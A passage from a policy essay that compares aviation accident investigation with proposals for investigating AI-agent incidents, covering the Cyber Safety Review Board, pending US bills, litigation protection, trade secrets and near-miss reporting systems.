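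The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can investigate American air accidents without being asked. Airlines have to preserve the wreckage and the recorders until its investigators take over. The aircraft's manufacturer, the airline and the Federal Aviation Administration supply technical experts, because they know the aircraft best, but the NTSB keeps their lawyers and insurers out of the investigation. The board's five members decide the probable cause themselves. They can recommend changes but can't impose them or punish anybody, and the law doesn't allow the board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

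Parts of aviation's approach would transfer easily to AI agents. For example, a software firm could explain its product to investigators without writing their conclusions. Other parts depend on groundwork that aviation has already done. Regulations require most airliners to carry recorders that can survive a crash, but no general rule requires AI agents to keep logs. Air investigations also often take more than a year. If an investigation of an AI agent took that long, the provider might withdraw the underlying model before it ended, and investigators could no longer rerun it.

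### The empty Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021 to review major computer incidents, using the NTSB as a model. The board completed reviews of a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, the hacking group Lapsus$, and an intrusion into Microsoft's email service, which it blamed on avoidable errors by the company. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, during an investigation of Chinese hacking of telephone networks. Hanson (2026) reports in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that the board was still empty when the outages of November 2026 began.

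The organisations that had failed therefore largely investigated themselves. The FAA, for example, worked with its contractor L3Harris. Officials at the FAA's parent department quickly cited the grounding of flights as a reason to fund new equipment, a request FedScoop puts at about $50 billion. The FAA's explanation may still be right, and blaming a bad installation reflects badly on both the agency and its contractor. But blaming old equipment suited the department's funding request, and an outside board would have had no such request to defend.

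Rosenzweig (2026), in *Quo iisti CSRB?*, calls the organisations' explanations for all the outages self-serving but perhaps accurate. No federal agency had examined the failures together when Hanson wrote.

A full board might not have done so either. Its charter covered seriously harmful events whether or not a hacker caused them, but the board never reviewed an accidental outage. It had no subpoena power, and only the president and two other officials could assign it a case. Its independence was also in doubt. Tarah Wheeler, a security executive, told senators that an NTSB run the same way would have the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and a Delta Air Lines executive investigating crashes, according to Federal News Network's *Is the Cyber Safety Review Board working?* (2024). Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, replied that a board without conflicts of interest would know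 too little about the systems to be useful. He suggested a core of full-time members, with substitutes for anyone who had to step aside. This seems a sensible compromise for AI, where expertise is also concentrated in a few companies.

Two bills would create a successor. Senator Ed Markey proposed the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September. Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act in mid-November, days after the first outages.

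| | ROOT CAUSE Act | Markey's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Where the board would sit | Within the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | In an independent federal body with five members |
| Main features | Majority vote to open a case; rules on access to information and conflicts of interest | Subpoena power; public reports |
| Limits or extras | No power to regulate, enforce or assign liability | Would also study near misses and failures of oversight |

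Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* describes the first bill, and ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* describes the second. Markey's bill is closer to the NTSB model, whereas a board inside CISA might hesitate to criticise CISA or the department that dismissed the last board. Both bills focus on major incidents, so neither board would be likely to investigate a single lost payment.

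Infosecurity Magazine also reports a companion bill, the AI INSIGHT Act, which would require federal agencies to identify and monitor the AI agents on their networks and control what those agents can access. The bill received less attention than the proposed boards, but investigators can do little without the records it would create. Any of these bills that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

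### Lawsuits, secrets and false alarms

Companies fear that whatever they report will be used against them in a lawsuit. The NTSB keeps its conclusions out of court but leaves the underlying facts available, and a law on AI agents could do the same. It should protect the investigators' report but not the company's logs. Otherwise, the software firm could keep its most damaging records from the manufacturer by handing them to investigators.

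Trade secrets and private data are a stronger reason for caution, because an agent's log may contain both. Ezell and colleagues note that developers also have poor incentives to share some findings. They suggest that investigators could study sensitive systems on the company's premises or through a restricted connection. METR and Redwood's review shows that outsiders can read a developer's raw records and publish an informative analysis. Aviation investigators also have access to material they can't publish. The NTSB listens to cockpit recordings, but the law bars it from releasing the audio, so it publishes the relevant parts of a transcript.

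Regulators might also receive more reports than they can read. If agents in one country made 5 million payments a day and sent one in 10,000 to the wrong account, a duty to report each error would produce 500 reports a day. Companies could instead report large losses individually and send a quarterly count of the smaller ones, grouped by product and version. Regulators could then see a sudden rise in one product's errors even if every loss was small.

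Even with automated monitoring, reports from people will still be needed. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring tools, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. They also point out that companies may never detect harm spread thinly over many victims, so victims need a way to report to an authority too. California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public.

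False alarms would be common if companies had to report every suspicion. In the earlier invented example, six out of seven outages with a burst of requests had nothing to do with an agent. Publishing those reports immediately could damage an innocent supplier. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete report first, and an authority could keep such reports confidential until someone has checked them. The false alarms would also have some value, because investigators need to know how often each warning sign appears without an agent.

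Aviation has a separate channel for problems that haven't yet caused an accident. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can write to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it so that reports don't go straight to the regulator, and removes the names. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. Markey's bill would create a voluntary, anonymised system for near misses in cybersecurity. If a similar system existed for AI agents, a clerk with 30 seconds to approve each payment could report, before any money went missing, that this was too little time.

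Confidential reports can reveal hazards but are a poor measure of how common those hazards are, since nobody knows how many people stay silent. They also don't reach the victim. In the Medicare case, a confidential report to a safety board would not by itself have shortened the 29 days OpenAI took to tell the victim. A legislature could allow confidential reports of near misses and still set a deadline for notifying people whom an agent has harmed.
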